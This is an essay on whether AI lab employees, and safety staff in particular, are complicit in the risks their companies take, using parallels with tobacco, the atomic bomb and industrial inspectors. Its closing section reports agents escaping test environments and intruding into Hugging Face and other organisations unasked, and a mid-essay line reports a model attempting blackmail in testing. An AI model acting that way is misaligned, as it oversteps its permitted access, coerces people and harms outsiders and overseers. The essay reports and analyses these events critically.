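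Vardi's main example is Uber under its former chief executive, Travis Kalanick, when the company evaded regulations and dismissed safety problems. Vardi accepts that many employees knew nothing about this, but says many others knew and stayed. He cites the writer Upton Sinclair's observation that people rarely understand something if understanding it would reduce their pay.

One of two readers who disagreed in comments below the column thought it unfair to blame individual workers, who are caught between their values and their employers' expectations and can change little. That is a reasonable defence of a junior employee who has raised a concern and been overruled. It is a weaker defence of someone who has never raised one, because asking a question usually takes much less power than changing a policy. It does not excuse an executive, whose salary gives him an even stronger motive not to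 understand.

The other reader had worked at Google for 17 years before moving to Meta. He said that he had chosen jobs in user safety or legal compliance, that billions of people value these companies' services, and that he believed he could improve the companies from the inside. He may overestimate the good he does, but he has evidently thought about whether his work is right. Vardi offers no survey or other evidence of what technology workers ask themselves, and a person can ask a hard question honestly and still decide to stay.

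## Safety staff: reforming a harmful business from inside

The Meta employee who answered Vardi believed he could improve big technology companies from the inside. AI labs have teams who could say the same, since their job is to make the models less dangerous. A few chemists at cigarette companies had a similar aim. Other possible precedents are the physicists who objected to the atomic bomb while helping to build it, and the inspectors who work inside chemical plants and nuclear power stations.

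### Liggett's palladium cigarette

In 1953, researchers used cigarette tar to cause tumours in mice. Liggett then hired the research firm Arthur D. Little to find out which part of the smoke was responsible and how to remove it. Much of what we know about the project comes from lawyers' memos described in *Secret Attorney-Client Documents Are Evidence of Potential Crimes or Fraud* (1997), a report by congressional staff for the Committee on Government Reform and Oversight.

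The researchers traced the tumours mainly to polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons, chemicals that form when tobacco burns. They burned tobacco with several hundred additives and found that the metal palladium worked best, apparently by stopping these chemicals from forming. Adding nitrate reduced the hydrocarbons further. In the best results, tar from the treated tobacco gave mice 88% fewer non-cancerous tumours than ordinary tar did, and no cancerous ones. Liggett also designed a filter to remove the extra nitrogen oxide and other irritants from the smoke. By the end of 1978 it had spent $13 million on this testing, and the lawyers predicted "major health benefits" in one of their memos.

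Joseph Greer, Liggett's general counsel, set out the legal risks of the new cigarette in a draft memo in October 1977. Liggett had been telling courts that painting tar on mice proved nothing about smoking. If it now presented the same kind of test as evidence that the new cigarette was safer, Greer wrote, it would have "obliterated its defense". The company might also have to put stronger warnings on its existing brands. He thought advertising the new cigarette could bring a wave of lawsuits and "infinite liability".

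Liggett never sold it. James Mold, the assistant director of research, testified that the company had abandoned the project in about 1979 because it feared litigation, according to SourceWatch's *James D. Mold*. He told the *New York Times* in 1994 that his team had written a paper about the work but the company would not let them publish it. SourceWatch also mentions that Philip Morris apparently threatened to retaliate if Liggett broke ranks with the industry.

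Givelber (2005), in *Pure Smoke*, argues that fear of federal regulation, marketing problems and opposition from public health groups may have influenced the industry's handling of safer cigarettes more than lawsuits did. He points out that British American Tobacco also denied in Britain that smoking caused disease, although smokers there were much less likely to sue.

The palladium cigarette might have disappointed anyway. Tests on mouse skin are weak evidence about human lungs and no evidence about heart disease. In 2001 a sister company of Liggett sold a palladium-treated cigarette called Omni, but few smokers bought it.

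Mold worked on a real danger and apparently made progress, so he deserves much less blame than the executives who shelved the result. But he couldn't put the cigarette on sale or tell other scientists how to make it, so more than twenty years of work protected nobody. One important difference is that AI labs regularly sell models that include their safety teams' improvements, and say so publicly.

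### How filters reassured smokers

Cigarette companies did sell one safety feature, the filter. *Illusion of filtration* (Cummings, Roberson and colleagues, 2023) reports that filtered brands grew from 1.4% of American sales in 1952 to more than 40% by the end of the decade. Companies made explicit health claims for some early brands. But smokers compensated, as they later did with light cigarettes. The head of research at Philip Morris noticed this in 1961, and a Brown & Williamson memo of 1976 recorded that people who had switched to filtered cigarettes for their health got at least as much tar and nicotine as they would have from unfiltered ones.

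Studies since the 1960s have found less lung cancer among people who smoked filtered brands. Cummings and colleagues doubt that the filter explains all of the difference. They found in Philip Morris's records on nine popular brands that the filtered ones contained less tobacco. In 1960 the six filtered brands averaged about 0.87 grams per cigarette and the three unfiltered ones about 0.98 grams.

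A filter that removes some tar can still do harm overall, even if the engineer who designed it meant well, because a worried smoker who might have quit may switch brands instead. Lab safety staff have more reason to worry about this precedent than about Mold's, because their work, unlike his, reaches the public.

### The physicists who objected to the bomb

Drake Thomas takes Joseph Rotblat as his model. Rotblat joined the American atomic bomb project in 1944 because he feared Germany would build a bomb first. Late that year he learned the Germans had given up, and he left. He seems to have been the only scientist who resigned from the project for reasons of conscience. Security officers suspected him of spying, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues his real reason for leaving, so his resignation had no visible effect on the bomb or on the people building it. His influence came later,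 through the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War and helped lead to arms control treaties. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

James Franck, a German refugee and Nobel laureate, had joined the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory on condition that he could put his views to senior officials before anyone used the atomic bomb. In June 1945 he chaired a committee of seven scientists who urged the government not to attack Japan without warning. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, and predicted that a surprise attack would start an arms race. Franck took the report to Washington but could not see the secretary of war. A panel of four leading physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, the head of the Los Alamos laboratory, then advised that no demonstration was likely to end the war.

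Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, had drafted the letter that Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939 about the possibility of a bomb. In 1945 he wrote to Roosevelt again, asking him to consider the long-term dangers before using the bomb, but Roosevelt died before the letter reached him. Szilard then circulated petitions in Chicago. About 70 people signed the final one, which asked President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender on published terms. The army delayed the petition, and Truman almost certainly did not see it before the bombing of Hiroshima.

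According to Thomsen's *Physics and Military Research*, Szilard believed that the scientists had a special responsibility to advise on how the government used their invention. Oppenheimer replied that they had no special expertise in world politics and should defer to people who did. Edward Teller at first agreed with Szilard, but Oppenheimer persuaded him otherwise. Oppenheimer's argument would have been more persuasive if he had not been helping to decide how the invention would be used.

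Neither the scientists who left nor those who stayed changed what happened at Hiroshima. Those who stayed did warn in writing of the arms race, and after the war, when some of the secrecy had lifted, they lobbied successfully for civilian control of atomic energy. But on Lepora and Goodin's account, signing a petition could only show that the scientists did not share the government's purpose, and it did not undo their contribution to the bomb.

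They are also an imperfect model for safety staff, because most of them had helped to build the weapon. A closer equivalent at a lab would be a capabilities engineer who protests how the company uses a model.

### Inspectors and the power to stop

The most favorable comparison for safety staff is with a safety engineer at a chemical plant. Few people think the engineer is complicit in running a dangerous business, because society wants the chemicals and the plant would be less safe without the engineer. But the comparison holds only if the business is legitimate and someone acts on what the engineer finds.

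In January 1986 engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching Challenger in cold weather. Their managers overruled them after NASA objected, and seven astronauts died. As a further safeguard, American nuclear power stations have resident inspectors who work on site but are employed by the government, which can order a reactor to shut down.

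Lab safety staff are closer to the Thiokol engineers, because they work for the company whose product they judge. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials assessed its capabilities. In both cases, the government had the power to stop a release.

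Inspectors also need to be able to correct their employer's claims. In the 1980s Roy Woodruff, whom Thomsen describes as a whistleblower, thought his colleagues at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory were overselling an X-ray laser meant for missile defence. A lab evaluator who sees her employer exaggerate a model's safety may face the same choice between keeping quiet and speaking up outside the company.

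### The argument that safety work is complicit

Remmelt Ellen, who has helped run the AI Safety Camp training programme, complained to the career advisers 80,000 Hours that they were listing jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic as AI safety work. Some were in IT support or product engineering. He thought that even genuine safety research helped the labs, because they could use it to look responsible, resist stricter rules and recruit idealistic engineers.

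Ellen also questions whether the work deserves to be called safety. In other industries, he argues, engineers make a machine safe by first narrowing what it is for and who will use it, whereas labs want a machine that everyone can use for everything. He would welcome safety staff who narrowed a model's uses, but he would rather labs left nearly ceremonial safety jobs unfilled and openly admitted to being reckless.

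Another critic advises every software engineer who asks about joining a frontier lab against it. He credits labs with some landmark safety research, but thinks most of their safety work either enables further scaling or provides an excuse for it. His best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people compare a model's answers and training then rewards the kind they prefer. Researchers who worried about safety did much to develop it, and it made chatbots polite and useful enough to sell. He adds that engineers can use a test for a dangerous ability as a target for improving the model, and that research into how models work might suggest ways to make them more efficient.

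The point about sales is well supported, since ChatGPT depended on this kind of training. It is less clear that labs need safety teams to look respectable. xAI has raised billions of dollars even though researchers at rival labs have publicly attacked its approach to safety. Labs would probably keep operating without safety staff if investors and customers don't insist on having them.

### Whether the danger would be greater without them

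This is the usual defence of safety staff, and it is plausible if the lab would release the same models with or without them. But suppose, with invented numbers, that each new model has a 3% chance of causing a disaster and that safety staff reduce it to 2%. If their work also makes the lab confident enough to release two models instead of one over the same period, the total risk rises from 3% to almost 4%. A safety employee therefore has to consider how her work affects the number and power of the models as well as the safety of each one.

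A reader who disagreed with Ellen defended safety staff on different grounds, arguing that even those with little power can see what is happening at the lab, keep a record of ignored concerns and expose reckless conduct. The reader added that capabilities researchers may take the danger more seriously if they have lunch every day with someone who is worried about it. Ellen replied that labs were already doing things worth exposing, and asked when safety staff would resist if not now.

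The critic who advises engineers against joining a lab has three doubts about waiting to blow the whistle. Labs will probably share their most sensitive information only with senior people, a whistleblower can usually act only once, and there may never be a moment when the danger becomes obvious to outsiders. These are good reasons for a junior engineer not to take a lab job just to be a future whistleblower, but insiders can still be useful. DeNoble and Wigand could tell the public about the tobacco companies' research only because they had worked there, although both spoke later than one would wish.

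Lepora and Goodin hold that contributing to a wrong can be justified and still count against a person. This view fits safety staff well. A researcher who joins a reckless lab because she expects to prevent a worse outcome may be right to do so, but she remains partly answerable for what the lab does. If she loses her influence there, she is no longer justified in staying.

### Sorting lab jobs by what they do

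80,000 Hours removed one of the engineering jobs that Ellen had complained about, because it looked more focused on capabilities than the original advertisement had suggested. In 2024, after the controversy over OpenAI's exit agreements, Conor Barnes, who ran the 80,000 Hours job board, said it would now list only information security and direct safety jobs at OpenAI. These were a small share of the company's vacancies. Barnes had lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to preventing catastrophe, but said listing a job did not mean endorsing the employer.

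Its career guidance also warns that some lab jobs may be very harmful. It most favours work on safety, security and governance and is most cautious about work that makes frontier models more powerful, though it says the experts it consulted disagreed.

Judging the job instead of the company is sensible, but the boundary between safety work and commercial work is unclear. A security engineer who stops criminals from stealing a model also protects the lab's most valuable asset. A safety researcher may develop a training method that the product team uses the following month. An applicant also can't learn from a list of acceptable jobs whether managers will listen to her.

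### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask for a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures a few days later. Support extended beyond safety staff to signatories such as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence.

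*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. Their support made it more influential, but it also suggests that signing carried little risk for many employees. Some were still cautious. On the first day, 267 of the 1,134 signatories were anonymous, according to a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026).

Sam Altman said the next day that he had discussed the "need" to slow down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The article described the labs as trapped because none could risk slowing down alone. Josh Gottheimer, a congressman from New Jersey, backed the statement on 4 August. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the labs to work together to prevent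 a catastrophe.

The lab employees were far more successful at being heard than Szilard, whose petition did not reach the president. But speeches and endorsements do not slow anything down. The statement called for government action and required nothing of the signatories' own employers, which probably made it easier for both companies to support it.

### A researcher's departure from Google DeepMind

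A dispute over military contracts was a harder test of employees' influence, because they wanted their companies to refuse a customer. While the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its restrictions on Claude, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to refuse similar demands, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. OpenAI soon made its own deal with the Pentagon.

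A research scientist at Google DeepMind spent months trying to prevent a similar deal. By his account, he collected about 250 colleagues' signatures on a private petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and wrote a 25-page proposal for limits on military use and a body to review contracts. Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told the researcher to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal, but the researcher never received an assessment.

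In April Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for any lawful government purpose. The contract says the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no veto over lawful operations. The researcher resigned and published his reasons, whereas Rotblat had agreed not to publish his.

He concluded that having "a seat at the table" does not work. His experience is good evidence against relying on it, because so many employees objected, including senior ones. But it is one case, told by someone who lost and who had no access to executives' private discussions. He also acknowledges that Google withdrew from a Pentagon drone contest in February after an internal ethics review. Employees had more success in 2018, when their protests led Google to give up a military AI contract. Employees' influence apparently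 depends on how much the company wants the business and how hard the government is pressing.

### Telling reform from cover

An outsider can judge a safety team partly by whether it can delay a release. A safety committee of OpenAI's board has had that power since 2024, but its members are directors, so this doesn't show that the people who run the tests can stop a release. A team that can only advise could still be useful, but it couldn't stop a manager determined to launch.

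Freedom to publish matters because it lets people outside the company act when managers will not. Mold's team was not free to publish, but Anthropic's researchers were in at least one instance, when they reported that Claude Opus 4 would attempt blackmail.

Written rules are weaker evidence of safety staff's influence than a record of those rules being used. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed publishing the weights of a new model, saying it needed more safety tests, and released them the following month. Altman announced the delay, and outsiders could not tell whether safety staff had forced it or he had simply agreed with them. A case in which staff objected and prevailed over executives who wanted to go ahead would be more revealing.

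A team that has never delayed a release may have had nothing serious to object to, but that becomes harder to believe as models become more powerful and tests find more problems. Before accepting a job, an applicant could ask when the team last delayed a release and whether it published the reason. If the lab can't name one delay, she has little reason to expect more influence than Mold had.

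## Blame for risk before harm occurs

James Mold worked for a company whose cigarettes were already killing people, whereas a safety researcher at an AI lab is trying to prevent a catastrophe that has not happened. This makes it harder to call her or her colleagues complicit, because complicity requires a wrong to contribute to. Tobacco lawyers contributed to a fraud, and Frans van Anraat contributed to Iraq's gas attacks. But if an AI system killed millions of people without being told to, and the lab had been honest about the danger, there would be no fraud and no customer who committed murder, and a court could not imprison the model.

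That leaves the lab as the only possible principal, and its only wrong may be exposing people to the risk. Its employees would then be complicit in endangering people, not in killing them. A critic can make this charge before the catastrophe happens, but has to explain why it is wrong to impose a risk that may never cause harm.

### Why imposing a risk can be wrong

Suppose a man points a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers at his sleeping neighbour's head and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty, and he leaves. She is unhurt and never finds out, but almost everyone would say that he wronged her.

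In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) explains this by a right not to be put at risk by other people. The right can't be absolute, because everyone who drives a car slightly endangers everyone else, so he asks when it can be overridden. He argues that larger total benefits aren't enough, since a factory could then poison its neighbours whenever its distant customers gained more. He also thinks it too strict to require every risk to benefit the person who bears it, because a stranger's car journey does nothing for the pedestrian he might hit. He concludes that people may expose someone to a risk only as "part of an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage". Driving can meet this condition because pedestrians also benefit from living in a society with cars, but the sleeping neighbour gains nothing from a society in which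 men do this.

Hansson's rule conflicts with the usual method of risk analysis, which is to multiply each harm by its probability and choose the option with the smallest total. In one of his examples, gas is leaking in a factory. A repairman can stop the leak but would have a 90% chance of dying. The alternative is to release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 people nearby a 0.1% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the repairman goes in and 10 if the gas is released, so by the usual method he should be sent in. Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse to send him, because it may be unfair to put nearly all the danger on one man.

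According to *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm*, the American legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues that a risk can harm a person by leaving her too few safe options. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, describes his comparison with laying traps where someone might walk, which leaves her fewer safe paths even if she never steps on a trap. The reviewer was not persuaded, and it is true that the sleeping neighbour wasn't about to choose anything. But if the danger from AI is real, Oberdiek's account fits it unusually well, because nobody can get away from it.

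According to another Jotwell review, Oberdiek also thinks people have a duty to describe the risks they impose in a way they could justify to others. A lab could describe its next training run as an update to a product that has never caused human extinction, or as an attempt to build something cleverer than its makers, and the two descriptions suggest very different odds. Oberdiek would judge the risk by the evidence available to a reasonable person, whatever the person imposing it believes.

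### Punishing danger without injury

Criminal law punishes some people who have injured nobody. Under the Model Penal Code, a 1962 draft that many American states have partly copied, a person commits reckless endangerment by recklessly doing something that may put someone else in danger of death or serious injury. Throwing bricks from a motorway bridge would qualify even if every brick missed. Reckless endangerment is usually a minor offence, though New York makes it a felony when someone creates a grave risk of death with depraved indifference to human life.

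The code sets no minimum probability. The risk must be substantial and unjustifiable, which depends partly on the reason for taking it. A surgeon may perform an operation that kills one patient in ten if the patient would probably die without it, but hardly anyone would accept the same odds for a practical joke. A prosecutor would struggle to use this offence against an AI lab, because she would have to prove that a particular piece of research put people in danger, and experts' estimates of that danger differ by orders of magnitude.

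In *Endangering Humanity* (2017), Catriona McKinnon proposes an international crime called postericide, which she defines as "intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity". She models it on drunk driving, where the driver is guilty even if he gets home safely, because he has done the type of thing that kills people. Someone would likewise commit postericide by creating or worsening an "extinction mechanism", a process that would wipe out humanity if it continued. McKinnon thinks that probably only groups such as states and large companies could do this. But international courts try individuals, so they would need principles for deciding which members answer for the group's conduct, and she leaves those for later work.

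According to McKinnon, every existing offence in international criminal law requires intention. McKinnon's proposed crime also includes recklessness, so it could apply to AI labs. *International Criminal Law and the Future of Humanity* proposes a different crime, omnicide, which covers only the intentional destruction of humanity. It would not apply to AI labs, because even their harshest critics rarely accuse them of wanting extinction.

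The comparison with drunk driving is imperfect because lawmakers can set an alcohol limit by studying accidents, but there are no statistics on human extinction. McKinnon relies on the philosopher Henry Shue, who argues that we may ignore exact probabilities if the possible loss is massive, prevention does not cost too much, and the loss is likely enough. Shue counts a loss as likely enough if we understand how it would happen and can see the conditions for it building up. Climate change meets these criteria fairly well. It is less clear that AI does, and McKinnon herself lists it among the technological dangers for which we have much less evidence and theory.

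She also worries that a law against postericide would make powerful people hide what they were doing, which could increase the danger. This is a particular problem for AI, because some of the most damaging evidence against the labs comes from their own employees' public statements.

### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, before any of his shares had vested, as Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing to build AI that could improve itself.

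Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger* reproduces his posts contrasting his two employers. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake. Those at Anthropic had, he wrote, but they believed they had to build the technology themselves because nobody else would act responsibly.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but thought the risk from present models was low. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that the extinction figure was Hubinger's own estimate, not Anthropic's.

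These statements supply much of the material for an argument against lab staff:

1. They believe there is a substantial risk that the technology they are building will kill everyone.
2. Nothing justifies taking that risk.
3. The people it endangers have not consented.
4. The staff contribute to it knowingly.

If all four claims are true of an employee, he is complicit in reckless endangerment on an enormous scale, even if no harm ever occurs.

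### What the staff believe, and whether they are right

Hubinger believes that the risk is substantial, but by Coxon's account many people at OpenAI don't, so the argument applies only to some staff. Timing also matters, because Coxon told CNN that "right now there's no risk of extinction", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. He and Hubinger fear a later system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it. On their view, the labs are like a man who is still drinking in a bar and has told everyone that he means to drive home. He hasn't endangered anybody on the road yet, but a friend who keeps buying him drinks is already doing something wrong.

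Sceptics doubt that AI poses a risk of extinction. The Salon writer who considers the extinction warnings self-flattery argues that language models only calculate probabilities and can't have beliefs or make decisions, but would still blame their creators for any harm that did occur. Forecasters are also generally less worried than Hubinger. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of prediction) put it at about 0.4%. Those forecasts predate most of the recent progress in AI, but they show that informed people can consider the risk and remain fairly calm.

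If sceptics about AI risk are right, lab staff are not endangering humanity. Pennsylvania courts have held that pointing an unloaded gun at someone is not reckless endangerment, because it puts nobody in danger. But a man who thinks the gun may be loaded and pulls the trigger anyway still shows contempt for his victim's life. Similarly, an employee who believes the lab's work endangers humanity still needs a justification for doing it, even if the sceptics are right.

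### The defences from benefit and from rivals

Labs expect AI to do a great deal of good. Even The Tribune's *AI eye-opener*, an editorial that accuses the companies of a reckless gamble, accepts that it is helping medicine, science and education. But AI could also be developed later, so its benefits justify hurrying only if having them sooner outweighs any safety a delay would add.

Suppose that waiting five years would cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 5%. With 8 billion people alive, the delay would save 400 million lives on average. About 60 million people die each year, so even an AI that prevented every death from the first day would save at most 300 million lives in those five years. Someone who shares Hubinger's estimate therefore can't easily justify hurrying by the lives AI might save, unless he thinks a delay would reduce the risk very little. If the risk is instead 0.1%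 and the delay halves it, the delay would save 4 million lives on average, while an AI that prevented just 2% of deaths would save 6 million over the same period. Someone who thinks the risk is that low can defend hurrying on these figures, though nobody really knows how much a five-year delay would reduce the risk.

The more common defence is that rivals would build the technology anyway. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop developing its models if it could not control their risks. The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that the company argued less cautious companies would dominate if it paused alone. This could be a good defence. If the chance of catastrophe is 10% with Anthropic developing AI and would be 12% without it, the company lowers the overall risk even though it contributes to it.

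But this defence works only if the company is right about its own effect. Each lab can believe it is more careful than the others, but they can't all be right. Adding a strong competitor may also make the other labs hurry. Anyone who relies on this defence should try to end the race as well as win it, and Anthropic's leaders have at least called for a coordinated slowdown. Coxon considers the company's efforts sincere but thinks no lab can responsibly build AI that surpasses humans unless governments step in or the labs slow down together.

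Individual engineers use the same defence when they say that someone worse would replace them. Antonin (2026), in *Good people refuse to do bad things*, asks those who claim they can change a company from inside to show what they have changed. That is fair, but Antonin also says that the researcher Jacob Coxon tried this at Anthropic and the company did not change. Coxon was there for only four months, and he said he had not seen it compromise safety to beat competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He worried that the pressure to race would eventually force it to do so.

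### Eight billion people who were not asked

Nobody asked the world's population to accept the risk, but that alone does not make imposing it wrong. If every risk needed the actual consent of everyone exposed, any pedestrian could veto driving. Philosophers sometimes ask instead what people would agree to under fair conditions. Hansson doubts that this helps, because cautious and adventurous people would agree to different things.

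Under his own rule, the test is whether the arrangement is fair and works to the advantage of the people at risk. A farmer in Malawi would die in an AI catastrophe along with everyone in San Francisco, but she owns no shares in the labs and can't vote for the politicians who regulate them. She might benefit from better medicine, but nothing guarantees that at present, so the arrangement looks unfair to her.

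Lab staff can reply that, unlike a cigarette executive who doesn't smoke, they and their children would die too. Sharing the risk suggests that they sincerely think the gamble is worthwhile, but it doesn't give them permission to endanger anyone else, just as it doesn't for a drunk driver.

### The colleague who never asked

Recklessness requires a person to be aware of the risk. Hubinger has said publicly that he is aware of it, so he looks more reckless than a colleague who has never thought about extinction. By Coxon's description, Anthropic's staff take the danger more seriously than OpenAI's, and it seems backwards that this would make them more reckless.

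Part of the answer is that the colleague is less innocent than he seems. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, so an AI researcher who still has not considered the question has probably been avoiding it. Lepora and Goodin would count that avoidance as knowledge. Similarly, the Model Penal Code presumes that a person who knowingly points a gun at someone is reckless, whether or not he believed it was loaded, because he ought to have checked.

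Checking once may not be enough either. Hansson imagines opening a revolver, finding it empty and saying he knows it is unloaded. If somebody then aims it at his head and asks to pull the trigger, he can reasonably refuse. He argues that the more there is to lose, the less we are entitled to treat a belief as certain. An engineer who is fairly sure that AI is safe may be sure enough to buy shares in his employer but not to risk everyone's life.

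Blame also depends on what people do when they are worried about a risk. Hubinger's statement is evidence of his state of mind, but making it was not a further wrong, and it gave governments and the public a chance to respond. He also works on reducing the danger. A researcher who privately agrees with him but makes the models more powerful and tells nobody is much harder to defend. If prosecutors treated posts like Hubinger's as confessions, people in his position would stop writing them and conceal their worries, as McKinnon feared.

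### Expected deaths

Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance that AI kills all 8 billion people within ten years is equivalent to 800 million expected deaths. Even if that estimate is a hundred times too high, the expected toll is 8 million, about as many people as tobacco kills in a year. But tobacco kills at least 70 million people over a decade, so by this measure AI is the greater danger only if the chance of extinction in that decade is above roughly 0.9%.

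Averages are a good guide to road deaths because there are thousands of accidents, but extinction can happen only once. The calculation's average of 8 million deaths matches neither possible outcome, since AI either kills everyone or doesn't. The calculation also leaves out people who would otherwise have been born later, and it treats a risk that people chose the same as one that somebody forced on them.

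It also doesn't give one employee's share. If a researcher's work raises the chance of extinction by one in a million, that makes 8,000 expected deaths. If someone nearly as good would otherwise have done the work, her effect might be a hundredth of that, or 80 deaths. A safety researcher could use the same method to claim that she saves 8,000 lives. Nobody can measure an effect of one in a million, so these results mostly reflect the size of the effect that was assumed.

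Lepora and Goodin's factors run into the same difficulty, because a badness score describes a wrong that actually happens. The simplest repair is to multiply badness by probability:

**blame = (responsibility × badness × probability × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)**

In the earlier example, the tobacco denial campaign had a badness of 10. If the campaign killed 8 million people, extinction would kill a thousand times as many, so extinction would have a badness of 10,000. Suppose a senior researcher has a responsibility of 0.8, a contribution of 0.01 and a shared purpose of 0, because the researcher wants nobody to die. As before, all of these numbers are invented.

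| Chance of extinction | Researcher's blame | Nearest person at the cigarette company |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | Executive who designed the campaign (9.0) |
| 1% | 0.8 | Honest toxicologist (0.8) |
| 0.1% | 0.08 | Invoice clerk (0.1) |

The blame assigned to the same person for the same job can range from a clerk's to an executive's, depending on a probability that nobody knows. Using each employee's own estimate of that probability brings back the paradox of the honest worrier in an extreme form. An employee who thinks the chance is 0.001% would get a ten-thousandth of the blame of a colleague who thinks it is 10%.

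Oberdiek's approach works better. Everyone at the lab has access to much the same evidence, so the same probability should apply to all of them. What each person knew or avoided knowing should count under responsibility instead. If the evidence supports 1%, the worrier scores 0.8, and a colleague who never asked and has a responsibility of 0.5 scores 0.5. The worrier's score is still slightly worse, but the gap is small enough for his warnings and precautions to offset.

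### When the older dangers were still forecasts

By 1953 smokers were already dying of lung cancer, so the open question for cigarette makers was what caused those deaths, rather than whether harm would occur. British and American researchers had compared lung cancer patients with other people and found many more heavy smokers among the patients. In February 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the published research and concluded that it tended to confirm the link. A manufacturer could reasonably have wanted more evidence, but already had enough to warn customers while looking for it.

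Exxon's managers around 1980 did have a good forecast of harm. Scientists had understood since the nineteenth century how carbon dioxide warms the planet, and instruments showed it accumulating. This evidence satisfies Shue's test of likelihood, although people could argue about the cost of burning less oil. Selling oil in 1980 while publishing research on the danger was defensible, because the warming would be gradual and governments still had time to act. AI lab staff who fear a sudden catastrophe can't count on having time to correct a mistake.

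The closest precedent for AI is a calculation by the wartime physicists. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb would get hot enough to fuse nitrogen in the air, starting a reaction that would burn the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe calculated that this was extremely unlikely. On the eve of the first test, in July 1945, Enrico Fermi jokingly offered to take bets on whether the atmosphere would ignite. In a 1946 report, written after the United States had exploded several bombs, Teller and two colleagues explained that burning air would lose energy faster than the reaction could supply it. They still recommended more work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

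Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later gave an interviewer the impression that they would have stopped if the chance had been more than about three in a million. Bethe disputed the story and said the danger had never been real. If Compton did use that limit, he was willing to accept up to about 7,000 expected deaths in a world of 2.3 billion people, almost none of whom knew about the test. Hubinger's 10% is more than 30,000 times that limit.

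The physicists behaved better than that secrecy suggests, because they took the worry seriously enough to do the calculation before the test. But such calculations could be wrong. In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would hardly react. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

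AI researchers have nothing like Bethe's calculation, because no theory predicts what a system much cleverer than people would do. Hubinger's 10% and a sceptic's 0.1% are both informed guesses. Without a reassuring calculation, no lab could honestly claim to have met Compton's limit, though the lack of one doesn't show that the danger is real.

### The intrusions of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had got out of test environments and into real computer systems without permission. Fortune reported that both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and safeguards.

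In the more serious case, in July, OpenAI's agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Coxon said the agents had acted "entirely of their own accord", according to International Business Times, and called attacks like this one warning shots. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in before OpenAI realised that its agents were probably responsible. Anthropic said its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

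These intrusions are a small example of the missing-principal problem. If a person had broken into Hugging Face, prosecutors could have charged him with a crime. But nobody at OpenAI told the agents to do it, so the most plausible wrong is in how the company set up and supervised the test. Because the intrusions harmed Hugging Face, critics no longer have to rely on forecasts to argue that careless testing harms outsiders.

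A sceptic can accept every detail of the record and still put the chance of extinction near zero. Nobody died, and people contained the agents once they knew what was happening. Breaking into a server is very far from killing 8 billion people, and several of the failures came from ordinary human mistakes in setting up tests.

But the intrusions do show one part of the mechanism that Coxon and Hubinger fear. Models did something harmful that nobody had asked for, and at OpenAI the people in charge found out late. Shue's test requires us to understand how a disaster would happen, and we now understand this slightly better. Staff also have less excuse, because an engineer who leaves a test environment badly sealed can no longer say, as he could before that July, that he had no reason to expect an attack on a stranger's computers.
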